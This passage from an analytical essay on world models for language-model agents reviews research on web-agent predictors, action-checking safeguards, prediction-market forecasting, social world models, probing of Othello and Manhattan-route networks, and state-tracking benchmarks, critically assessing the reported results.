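The coffee-shop results show how such testing can go wrong, since the four models would have looked almost equal on average error alone. In PoE-World, rules that excluded physically impossible scenes raised planning successes in *Montezuma's Revenge* from two in nine attempts to five in nine, but the accuracy of next-state predictions rose only from 30 to 31 percent. Nine attempts is a small sample, but both results suggest testing a world model on the decisions it will inform as well as on its average error.

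Another argument for a separate world model is that it can learn from records of the particular setting it has to predict. Gkountouras and colleagues say that a language model's common-sense knowledge of cause and effect may be incomplete, wrong, or inapplicable in a particular place, as it was for Smallville's one-person dormitory bathroom. A predictor trained on that building's records would learn the local rule, whatever people usually write about dormitories. Similarly, a predictor trained on till receipts would learn that a person buys bacon every week, even if that person writes about eating less meat. This advantage lasts only while the records resemble the case at hand, and it can shrink quickly when they don't, as Chae and colleagues found on unfamiliar websites.

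Training a separate world model on café sales also leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it can't damage the language model's ability to write a conversation or understand a new instruction. Separation is useful commercially too, because many of the strongest models are available only through their owners' services, and outsiders can't retrain them. Chae and colleagues could still add their predictor to agents that ran on such models.

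### A world model that checks actions

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests using a world model as a safeguard. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" as a system that forms theories about the world from evidence and takes no actions itself. When a language model or an agent recommends an action, people could use the Scientist AI to predict the consequences. It would give several possible outcomes and their probabilities, drawn from competing theories so that the prediction doesn't rely on a single theory that may be wrong. An action with too great a risk of harm would not go ahead.

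Worden argues that such a safeguard has to model people as well as physics. For example, an agent at a bank might propose emailing customers that withdrawals will be limited from tomorrow. A physical model would predict no harm from sending the email, but a model of depositors would assign a high probability to a queue outside every branch by noon.

Worden also wants the safeguard built from symbolic AI or conventional software, without any neural networks. Worden argues that engineers trust a device when they have a simple theory of how it works, because the theory covers cases they never tested. The only full theory of a large neural network is the list of its billions of weights, so passing one test guarantees nothing about the next. If Worden is right, neither Chae and colleagues' predictor nor most of the trained models described here could serve as a safeguard. Programs could, but nobody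 knows how to write the one for depositors. Worden's standard may be stricter than necessary, since in the same paper Worden accepts a driverless taxi as safe if it can be expected to drive better than people and nobody can sabotage it. Evidence that it drives better would come largely from its driving record.

A more limited check tests only whether an action is possible. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) fine-tunes one language model to predict what must be true before an action and another to predict what the action will change. A separate procedure compares the predicted preconditions with the current state. With the right rule about opening hours, this kind of check would have kept Smallville's residents out of the closed shops.

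Either kind of check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the language model's. If engineers fine-tune the checker from a similar language model, on transitions that a third model generated, all three may miss the same danger.

### What it costs

The main drawback is the need for data. Chae and colleagues needed 14,000 transitions for five websites, and Gkountouras and colleagues needed a million images for a grid of 64 squares. With only 15,000 images, the match between their learned numbers and the true variables (measured by R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.99 to 0.60. CASSANDRA needed only 84 recorded runs of the theme park, but Lymperopoulos and colleagues made those runs with a planner that had access to the real simulator, which nobody has for a country.

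Developers can also have a language model generate the data. Li and colleagues describe Simia, in which a language model simulated the user, the agent and the environment and produced over 90,000 artificial transitions from a few real examples. This requires little real data, but it loses much of the benefit of learning from actual outcomes, because the outcomes in the data are again a language model's predictions.

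The interface also limits the world model, because a fixed list of variables leaves out whatever its designers didn't foresee. Lymperopoulos and colleagues specified which of CASSANDRA's variables were certain and which were uncertain, and modelled six of the uncertain ones. Modelling a seventh would require training data for it. A predictor that accepts free text can take a rumour about food poisoning as input, but it may not have learned anything about rumours in training.

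Choosing among predictions adds another source of error. If the world model overestimates some results and underestimates others, the highest-scoring action will tend to be one whose result it overestimated. Proposing more actions gives the agent more good options, but also more chances to pick an overestimated one. A frozen language model may also ignore or misread an accurate prediction. When Chae and colleagues had the language model revise its own action after reading the predicted result, it succeeded on only 13.4 percent of map tasks, compared with 22.3 percent when a scorer chose the action.

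Finally, errors build up over a rollout. On the grid, the causal model was right 95.4 percent of the time for a single step and 76 percent of the time for eight steps. The eight-step figure would have been 69 percent if each step failed independently, so errors accumulated more slowly than that. Over longer periods, even a very accurate model is likely to make a mistake. One that is right on 99 percent of days, with independent errors, would get through a year without a mistake less than 3 percent of the time. A web agent avoids most of this problem because it looks one click ahead and then reads the real page. Someone forecasting the effects of a two-year tax change can't check the full forecast against real results until the two years are over.

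## World models trained to predict social change

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses price records from prediction markets to train an explicit world model of collective belief. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, such as a central bank raising interest rates in December. A price of 60 cents means that traders as a group put the chance at roughly 60 percent. News moves the prices and the exchanges record every move, so a forecaster can check some predictions about society the next day.

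In Yu and colleagues' model, the state is the text of a question and its closing prices over the past 16 days. A news report serves as the action, and the model predicts the next day's closing price. They preferred markets to surveys and social media because traders have money at stake, which gives them a reason to think carefully. But a price reflects only the people who trade, and those who bet more have more influence on it. It also measures what traders expect, which may differ from what they want, since a voter can bet on a candidate they dislike.

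### Finding the news behind a price move

A typical question in the data has more than ten candidate articles for each day's move, and no record shows which of them moved the price. Yu and colleagues divide the problem among three language models:

- A *labeller*, the large frozen model Qwen3.5-397B, sees the price both before and after the news. It scores each article from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to have caused the move.
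- An *attributor* has to guess the labeller's verdict without seeing the new price.
- A *transition model* takes the price history and one article, and predicts how far the price will move.

The attributor and the transition model are separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and only these two are trained.

The labeller scores each article separately, so the scores don't add up to 100. The program turns each score into odds and compares them with a "no news" option that has odds of 1. An article with a score of 90 has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and one with a score of 20 has odds of 0.25. Dividing each option's odds by the total of 10.25 gives the articles weights of 0.88 and 0.02, which leaves 0.10 for "no news". If only the weaker article had appeared, "no news" would have had a weight of 0.80.

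Training then minimises

L = −Σ π_i log P(next state | state, event i) + Σ π_i log(π_i / p_i)

where π_i is the labeller's weight for event i and p_i is the attributor's. The first sum trains the transition model. Since that model predicts a single number with a fixed spread around it, the sum reduces to a weighted squared error:

Σ π_i (actual move − predicted move for event i)²

The transition model therefore learns mostly from the articles to which the labeller attributes the price move. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the attributor's weights match the labeller's. The "no news" option always predicts an unchanged price, so the transition model learns nothing from days when that option has all the weight.

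To make a forecast, the program combines the two trained models:

forecast = current price + Σ p_i × predicted move for event i

Suppose the price is 0.60. The attributor gives one event a weight of 0.2 and another a weight of 0.1, and the transition model predicts moves of +0.10 and −0.05. The forecast is 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.615. The remaining weight of 0.7 belongs to "no news" and adds nothing. A user can also skip the attributor and ask what the first event would do by itself, which gives 0.70.

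### Results on Kalshi and Polymarket

The dataset, SWM-Bench, has 12,789 transitions from Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, between December 2022 and January 2026. Most prices barely move on most days, so Yu and colleagues removed many of the flat days. They trained on data from before 1 November 2025 and tested on later data. Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025, so its training data could not have included the test period. GPT-5.5, one of the models they compared it with, came out in April 2026, so its training data might have, which would give it an advantage.

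The table shows how often each method got the direction of a price move right. In "attributed" cases, the labeller identified at least one article as a cause of the move.

| Method | Kalshi, all | Kalshi, attributed | Polymarket, all | Polymarket, attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social world model | 58.9% | 84.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5, given the same news | 56.4% | 71.1% | 33.7% | 53.4% |
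| PatchTST, prices only | 53.6% | 28.9% | 59.2% | 51.5% |
| DLinear, prices only | 49.2% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 58.4% |

The 84.5 percent is much less impressive than it looks, because the labeller picked those cases after seeing the outcome. It is instructed to score an article 0 if the news would push a rational trader in the opposite direction to the actual move. If a price falls after good news, perhaps because traders had expected even better, that article can't count as the cause. In the remaining cases, the price moved in the direction some article suggested, so any model that reads the news sensibly should do well. A forecaster can't know in advance on which days that will happen.

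GPT-5.5 was tested on the same selected cases, so comparing the two models is fairer than looking at the 84.5 percent alone. However, only the social world model had learned from the labeller's judgements. About 140 of Kalshi's 760 test cases are attributed, and on those the social world model got about 19 more right than GPT-5.5. Its lead over all 760 cases is also about 19, so the two models did about equally well on the other 620 or so, where both were right only slightly more than half the time.

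On the full Polymarket test, models given no news did better than the social world model. Yu and colleagues suggest that automated trading drives more of the price moves there. They found that 42 percent of large moves on Polymarket reverse, compared with 17 percent on Kalshi, and a model can learn to predict reversals from prices alone.

Yu and colleagues also measured the size of the errors. They divided each method's average error by the error from repeating the last price, so a score above 1 is worse than assuming no change. On all cases, the social world model did worse than this baseline, scoring 1.013 on Kalshi and 1.141 on Polymarket. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than the baseline, scoring 0.997 and 0.985. It probably predicted no change often, which would explain its 33.7 percent, since a no-change prediction counts as a wrong direction whenever the price moves. On the attributed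 cases, the social world model improved to 0.800 and 0.933.

Yu and colleagues also replaced the attributor's weights with the labeller's during testing, which raised directional accuracy on Kalshi's attributed cases to 89.4 percent. They conclude that the transition model works well once it has the right event, and that finding that event is the difficult part. But the labeller had access to the direction of the price change when it chose the event, so its choice reveals part of the answer. A cleaner test would have someone choose the event without seeing the new price.

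The labels also depend heavily on the labeller. Qwen3.5-397B found a cause in the news for 11.9 percent of transitions, while the smaller Qwen3-32B found one for 47.8 percent. Some labels look sensible. For example, when the price of a contract on a Japanese interest rate rise went from 0.690 to 0.844, the labeller cited an earlier report that the Bank of Japan would consider raising rates. Others don't, such as one that attributed a fall in a contract on the cryptocurrency Ethereum to an article saying that Ethereum was trading flat. The labeller often reused that article for other Ethereum contracts, whichever way they had moved.

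### One event at a time, from outside the market

Yu and colleagues assume that a single event explains each price move. Suppose an inflation report and a central banker's speech together raise a price by 0.10. Training pulls the predicted move for each article towards the full 0.10, so the prediction for the speech alone will be too large. Forecasts can also be too small, because the attributor's weights never add up to more than 1. The forecast therefore can't exceed the largest move predicted for any one article, even if several important reports arrive on the same day.

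The other assumption is that events are *exogenous*, which here means that, given recent prices, the news comes from outside the market and isn't a result of the price move. A scheduled interest rate decision fits this well, but an article about traders deserting a candidate, written because the price fell that morning, does not. Such an article can still be among the events the program considers, because it accepts news published at any time before the closing price it has to predict.

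Prices can also affect the events they are supposed to forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that this effect is strongest when a price is public and credible, its changes last, and people are trying to coordinate under uncertainty. For example, donors might abandon a candidate whose price has dropped, making defeat more likely. Yu and colleagues accept that when exogeneity fails, their model may still predict the price but no longer measures an event's effects.

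This matters most for hypothetical news. When the input described an imaginary 30 percent crash in oil prices, the model lowered the probability of a Japanese rate rise by 0.16, which is reasonable because cheaper oil reduces inflation. But it also lowered the probability by 0.13 in response to news of record corporate profits due to a weak yen. It should have raised the probability, because a weak yen makes imports more expensive and puts pressure on the central bank to raise rates.

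The model also predicts only one day ahead. A month-long rollout would need a month of future news, which no part of the system predicts.

### Writing down what each person knows

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, use the same term for a model of a single conversation. Its state is a structured record of the situation at each moment and of what each person observes, thinks, feels and does.

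Suppose that while Ben is in the storeroom, the café owner tells Ana, a barista, that coffee now costs $3.30. The record lists the new price as part of the state and the announcement as one of Ana's observations, but lists no observations for Ben. A language model that reads the story as ordinary text may lose track of Ben's belief that coffee still costs $3.00, but including the record in its prompt gives it that information in writing.

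Zhou and colleagues had one language model write these records from stories and conversations, then gave both the original text and the record to the model answering questions. Adding the record improved results in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five tests. The largest gain came on a test in which people join and leave a conversation, where the average share of conversations for which a model answered every question correctly rose from 39 to 50 percent. In a sample of 64 failures on another test, about 80 percent came from mistakes in the record rather than in reasoning from it.

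To predict what happens next, the model estimates two probabilities:

P(other people's actions | state)

P(next state | state, other people's actions, own action)

Zhou and colleagues prompted an existing language model with the record instead of training a transition function for either step, so their world model is explicit but not separately trained. In their method, called Foresee and Act, an agent drafts a reply, the world model predicts the next social state, including how the other person might take the reply, and the agent then revises its draft. In tests on 100 difficult role-played conversations in which each side had a private goal, the method raised the agents' scores for reaching their goals by up to 18 percent, though some combinations of agent and world model did no better or did worse.

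### Several possible replies and their probabilities

Foresee and Act predicts only one next state, which can mislead a negotiator. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who can ask for $80 or $90. If the buyer would accept $80 with probability 0.9 and $90 with probability 0.6, acceptance is the most likely reply to both prices, so a seller who sees only that prediction would ask for $90. But the expected revenue is $72 from asking for $80 and $54 from asking for $90.

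Their model therefore returns several groups of similar replies for each proposed action. Each group has a sample reply, a probability, and the average result, both immediately and at the end of the conversation. The program calculates each action's expected result, and a language model then chooses an action, usually given the two most likely replies to each.

To create the training data, Pham and colleagues saved a simulated conversation at the point where an agent was about to act. They repeated the same action from that point 50 times, with language models playing the other people, and grouped the replies. If a buyer accepted in 30 of the 50 runs, they gave acceptance a probability of 0.6. They trained a world model with 4 billion parameters on 12,247 examples built this way, first to reproduce the groups and then, by reinforcement learning, to match the recorded replies more closely.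 The world model saw the other people's private goals only if they had revealed them.

One of the test environments had customers negotiating with restaurants and building contractors. These are the customers' average gains, in the simulation's currency:

| What the customer's agent had to go on | Average gain |
|---|---|
| No predictions | 180 |
| Foresee and Act | 188 |
| One reply from a trained model | 206 |
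| 30 replies sampled from a trained model | 256 |
| Grouped replies with probabilities | 273 |
| Only the likeliest of those groups | 244 |

The grouped replies did best partly because their model had extra reinforcement learning, which the other trained models did not have. Without it, the figure was 261, only slightly ahead of the 30 sampled replies. The grouped model also needed much less computation, generating about 800 tokens per action in another environment, compared with about 13,000 for 30 samples. Across five environments, including two it had not been trained on, it had the best average on 13 of 15 measures.

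Pham and colleagues could repeat an action 50 times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a central bank's announcement. Their records therefore show what an action causes, but only among language models, because no human took part in the conversations. In the example of the seller, asking for $90 is the better choice when the chance of acceptance exceeds 0.8. A world model trained on partners as agreeable as Smallville's residents might overestimate that chance and lead the seller to ask a price that real buyers would refuse.

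Fifty repetitions are also too few to measure rare reactions reliably. A reply with a true probability of 1 percent has about a 60 percent chance of never appearing in the sample. Pham and colleagues did not test whether replies assigned a 60 percent probability occur about 60 percent of the time.

### Modelling a population directly or person by person

Yu and colleagues predict a price without simulating the people who trade at it. They argue that simulating individual traders takes a lot of computation and is hard to calibrate. However, they didn't test any method that simulates traders, so their results can't show which approach forecasts prices better.

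*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simpler task, predicting how a population would divide among a few options. In the direct approach, a language model predicted the whole distribution at once. In the other, 40 simulated people, each based on a real Turkish respondent to the World Values Survey, made the same choice, and their answers were counted. On average, the most popular option's predicted share was 36 percent with the direct approach and 69 percent with the simulated people. The simulated people's answers were most concentrated when one option seemed the sensible one.

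Such bunching can arise when a language model gives each person the most likely answer. If each of 40 people has a 60 percent chance of choosing tea, about 24 will choose it, but the model will predict that all 40 do. Although each individual guess is reasonable, the total is too high by about 16.

Özkan did not compare those answers with real ones, but compared both approaches with the result of a past national election. The direct approach came close, assigning about 5 percent of the vote to the wrong parties. The simulated people gave the largest party 88.0 percent of the vote, when it had won 42.6 percent. As Özkan points out, the language model had probably read the result, so this is weak evidence for the direct approach. The simulated people also had no information about their party preference, unlike SocioVerse's simulated voters.

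Making simulated individuals more accurate doesn't reliably make the overall distribution of their answers more accurate. In one case in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), doubling the profile information made simulated people's answers to a question about immigration more accurate. But the answers also became more concentrated on "quite good", and the overall distribution moved away from the real one. Simulating more people made the distribution less variable without removing its bias. Conversely, *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes simulations of specific people that look plausible as a group, but whose answers on new material had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they represented.

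*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) distinguishes predicting recorded decisions from generating a whole sequence of them. When simulated people interact, errors in earlier decisions carry forward into later ones, so a model could predict each recorded decision well and still produce the wrong collective outcome. A model that predicts the population total directly avoids passing errors between simulated people, but its errors can still carry forward from one step of a rollout to the next.

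The direct approach gives up detail in return. A model of market prices can't show a campaign which voters changed their minds and, unlike AgentSociety, it has no variable for whether a social network suspends accounts that spread inflammatory messages. Direct models also need a long record of the quantity they predict. Prediction markets provide one for elections and interest rates, but few people bet on local questions, such as whether a café's regular customers will accept a higher price.

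Some designs combine the two approaches. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* describes one that gives each simulated person a learned summary of what the population has done so far, and another that also tracks how people are distributed among states. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to identify the groups of traders likely to move a price, predict how each will react to the news and then to the other groups, and combine their reactions into a forecast. After an unexpected fall in inflation, for instance, the groups might include trading desks, analysts and people who bet against the crowd.

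On the full Polymarket test, this model predicted the direction correctly 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for the social world model. On Kalshi it was slightly less accurate, at 56.9 percent against 58.9. On Polymarket, its average error was almost identical to the error from repeating the last price, and on Kalshi it was 9 percent larger. Human raters found its reasoning about the groups more plausible than that of a far larger model, but prices don't show who traded or why, so nobody can check whether the groups behaved as described.

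Zhao and colleagues also tested whether training a model to forecast prices helps it imitate individual people. Ordinary training of this kind made the model worse on three of four tests. The model improved on all four when the training included reasoning about groups and concentrated on price moves that it forecast better when given a hint about which groups had driven them. The gains were mostly modest. On a test of predicting which reply a particular person would prefer, accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.2 percent.

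## Whether a language model's own knowledge is a dependable world model

Most of social life leaves no price record to train on, so a simulation usually has to rely on what its language model learned from text. Supporters of implicit and explicit world models first part ways over how dependable that knowledge is. Some of the disagreement comes from the wording, since "the language model has a world model" can mean any of these:

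- Someone can read facts about the world from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text.
- The model's predictions all fit one underlying world.
- The model can keep track of a changing state over many steps.

A language model playing the café's owner could pass one of these tests and fail another. Researchers might be able to read the price of a coffee from its activations, but find that its predictions about customers change with the wording of the prompt. Or its predictions might be consistent with each other all morning, until it miscounts the remaining milk.

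### A game board inside the network

The best-known evidence that facts can be read from a network's activations comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs by enclosing them. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small GPT-type network only on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy without ever seeing the board or the rules. They then trained a *probe*, a second small model, to recover the board from the network's activations, and it performed well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that an even simpler probe, which only adds up weighted activations, also works. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to several other language models.

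A probe alone shows that activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes models that formed a representation of something new from their prompts but struggled to use it in a further task. The strongest reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mostly did better but didn't fully solve the task.

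Researchers could also probe for a simulated person's beliefs. For example, Ben, the café worker, was in the storeroom when the owner announced the new price. A probe of the model's activations might show that the simulated Ben believes coffee costs $3.00, but a forecaster would still have to check whether he charges the next customer that amount.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's predictions fit a single world. They trained three networks to predict the next turn in generated directions between the start and end points of real Manhattan taxi rides. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes computed after randomly changing the street lengths, and one from random walks. All three passed the usual tests. Nearly 100 percent of their predicted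 turns were legal, and a probe could identify the car's current intersection at least 91 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then added two tests of their own:

- *Compression*: if two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction*: if two routes lead to different places, some continuations are possible from only one of them, and the network should find those.

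They also forced the networks off their chosen routes by replacing some turns with random legal ones.

| Routes used in training | Compression | Distinction (share found) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, street lengths altered | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

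A model can predict the next turn well and still get such poor scores because different states often allow the same next step. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full. In the café, a contented regular and one who has already found a better place may both order the usual today, so a model can predict both orders correctly and still be wrong about whether each will keep coming next month.

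Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain these flaws. Yet 97 percent of the network's routes were valid even with detours at half of all turns. The incoherent map did little harm on this task, and the variety of the training routes seems to have mattered more.

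The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed immediately when Vafa and colleagues forced moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games of random moves did well. Text about people probably resembles the championship games more, because people mostly act for reasons. Few texts record a popular café tripling its prices for no reason, for example. A language model may therefore predict ordinary days well but go wrong after an unusual event, when a forecast would be most useful. The proof by Richens and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.

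The same split appeared when Vafa and colleagues gave puzzles about seating three people to some language models, which learn from far more varied material than taxi routes. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but it scored only 21 percent on compression, which tests whether a model recognizes that two different sets of clues leave the same seating plans open.

### Orbits without gravity

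Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be before Isaac Newton explained their motion by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on examples of the force itself to see what it would infer.

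The network's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different law in its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the examples contained enough information.

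Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn just enough about the board for the task they are trained on. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. Training on moves still helped with a new question, whether black or white had more discs. A transformer (the network design behind most language models) was right 96 percent of the time with that training and 75 percent without it. A model simulating a customer might likewise learn only what helps it predict the next line of a conversation, which could leave out the customer's plan to move away.

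In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems and had to fill in the remaining force values. The results were mostly poor. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the test measured whether the models would, unprompted, apply Newton's law, which they could surely have recited.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original failure to the network's design. They entered positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into 7,000 bins, added noise to the training inputs to limit the build-up of errors, and restricted the network to the most recent positions. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when given a long history of positions, and represented Newton's forces when the history was short.

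So learning by prediction can lead to the right law. But the last change works because a planet's next position depends only on its present and previous ones, which physicists already knew. Nobody knows an equally safe simplification for people. A customer may stay away because of an insult five years ago, and a model restricted to the past week would miss that unless someone had recorded the grudge in the state.

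### Keeping count

Language models track some kinds of state change better than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds. A value can be set once, like the café's street number, or overwritten, like the price of a coffee. It can also change by some amount, like the milk in the fridge, or be swapped with another value, as when two baristas trade shifts. In the paper's tests, several leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when values were set or overwritten. When values changed by an amount or were swapped, the models did worse as the sequences grew longer, and their scores fell to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

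A simulated café involves updates and swaps all day, which is a good reason to track its stock and money in code, as AgentSociety does with its residents' accounts.

In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on small worlds that change by fixed rules. The models had to predict which items would change and their new values. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model predicted.

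| Information the models had | Score early in the rollout | Score late in the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| General descriptions | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| General descriptions, plus true results after each action | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The middle row matches the situation of someone forecasting a society, who has neither complete rules nor future results to correct the rollout. In that condition, the models predicted which rules would take effect (scores of 0.28 to 0.50) better than they predicted the resulting values (0.03 to 0.15). A café owner might learn from such a model that a price rise will drive customers away, but not how many. The benchmark has only six worlds of this kind, and some models ran just once in each condition.

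In *CTE-Bench* (2026), where language models simulate software over 40 calls, the first wrong response typically came at the second or third call. The best model's score fell from 67 percent over the first ten calls to 54 percent over the last twenty. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) suggests that the number of changes to the state causes more trouble than the state's complexity. Models did better when the researchers skipped the early steps and started them from the resulting, more complicated state. A simulator could therefore write out the current state periodically, so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from a long history.

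Language models can sometimes track state accurately over long sequences, however. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model, compute a cryptographic code through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit would make the result wrong. Even with 99 percent accuracy per call, it would get the right answer only 14 percent of the time. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct. Another 71 never produced one, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

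Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. The model was relying on a written record, as a generative agent relies on its memory stream, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping the state in text than for depending on the weights to store it.

### What Flux compares

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* reports a much more lopsided result. The researchers invented a game called Flux so that no language model could have read about it. The board starts as the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left, and the other, the Amplifier, wins if the total passes 20. If neither has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

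A language model turned the written rules into a simulator, and a learning program practised in it for 30,000 games. The program then played 200 games against each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It won 79 percent of the games, and the language models won 11 percent. The paper attributes the other 10 percent to invalid moves, but it also reports replacing each invalid move with a random legal one, which should have let those games continue.

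The comparison does little to isolate the value of an explicit state. The language models had no practice games. They also received the current board before every move, so they didn't need to remember it, although they sometimes chose positions that no longer existed. During the matches, the program acted as a well-trained policy, looking up the value of each move in a table it had filled in during practice rather than using the simulator to look ahead.

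The paper's other matches support this reading, because they show that beating the trained Shrinker took neither practice nor long-range planning. An untrained, hand-written rule that looked only one move ahead won all 1,000 of its games as the Amplifier against the trained Shrinker. The language models played very badly in the same role, winning only 10 to 16 percent of their games, while random moves won 10.5 percent.

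A fairer test would let a language model try out moves in the simulator and compare its results with the same model's results without the simulator. The paper presents Flux as an illustration, and all three language models were old by the time it came out. Flux's entire transition function also fits in one paragraph, unlike the rules of a society, such as those by which neighbours fall out.

### Five text environments before and after training

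*From Word to World* gives better evidence on what training adds. It compares prompted language models with small trained ones on the same predictions in five text environments. The trained models used 40,000 to 160,000 recorded episodes or samples per environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best prompted model in most of the tests.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Consistency ratio, trained |
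|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (elementary science) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% | – |

The percentages are the share of predictions that match the true next state word for word, so some of the gain must come from learning how each environment phrases things. That may be why three examples helped Claude so much in TextWorld. For the chores and science tasks, the models also received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, but no one could supply such a description for a town.

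The last column measures whole rollouts. An agent acts inside the world model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when acting in the real environment

A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the world model also work outside it. By this measure, the world model does much better in TextWorld than in WebShop, although its single-step accuracy is lower in TextWorld. If every mismatch in TextWorld were a real error, only about 3 percent of ten-step rollouts would be error-free, so most mismatches were probably harmless differences in wording. Errors in WebShop were more damaging because the model had to invent search results. Starting the rollouts from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

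The ratio covers complete episodes, so it doesn't show how errors grow from step to step. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports this for similar environments. Its two kinds of world model passed about 96 to 97 percent of state checks during the first five steps and 89 to 92 percent after step 25.

Consistency also depended on which agent was acting. The training episodes came from GPT-4o, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini often did things that those episodes didn't cover. In a science test with 4,000 training episodes, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. Replacing some of the episodes with ones from three other agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised the ratio to 0.81. A world model of a town would have the same problem if its training data covered only sensible residents.

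World models helped agents most clearly when a mistake was irreversible. In WebShop, checking out ends the episode, so agents could simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the world model predicted failure. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rose from 29.4 to 34.9 percent. GPT-4-turbo went from 17.7 to 33.3 percent with two checks but reached only 25.6 percent with fifty. The stronger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained at most four points. World models also helped in training. Agents that learned from 1,000 simulated episodes of the science tasks did as well as agents that learned from 1,000 real ones. Agents that learned to predict the environment before reinforcement learning gained 15 percent on those tasks.

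Together, these results favour a trained model wherever someone can record enough transitions. Later systems extend the approach. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, learned to predict the next observation in seven domains, but those domains are still software and websites.

### Stories and conversations

*NarrativeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models predict plot events in audio dramas, which is closer to simulating people than predicting how shops or software behave. GPT-5's score fell from 0.93 to 0.73 as the horizon grew from 10 to 200, while a specialised world model's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. This supports using a separate model for long stories, though the same researchers built both the benchmark and the specialised model. The result also may not apply to a simulated neighbourhood, where events don't follow the conventions of a plot.

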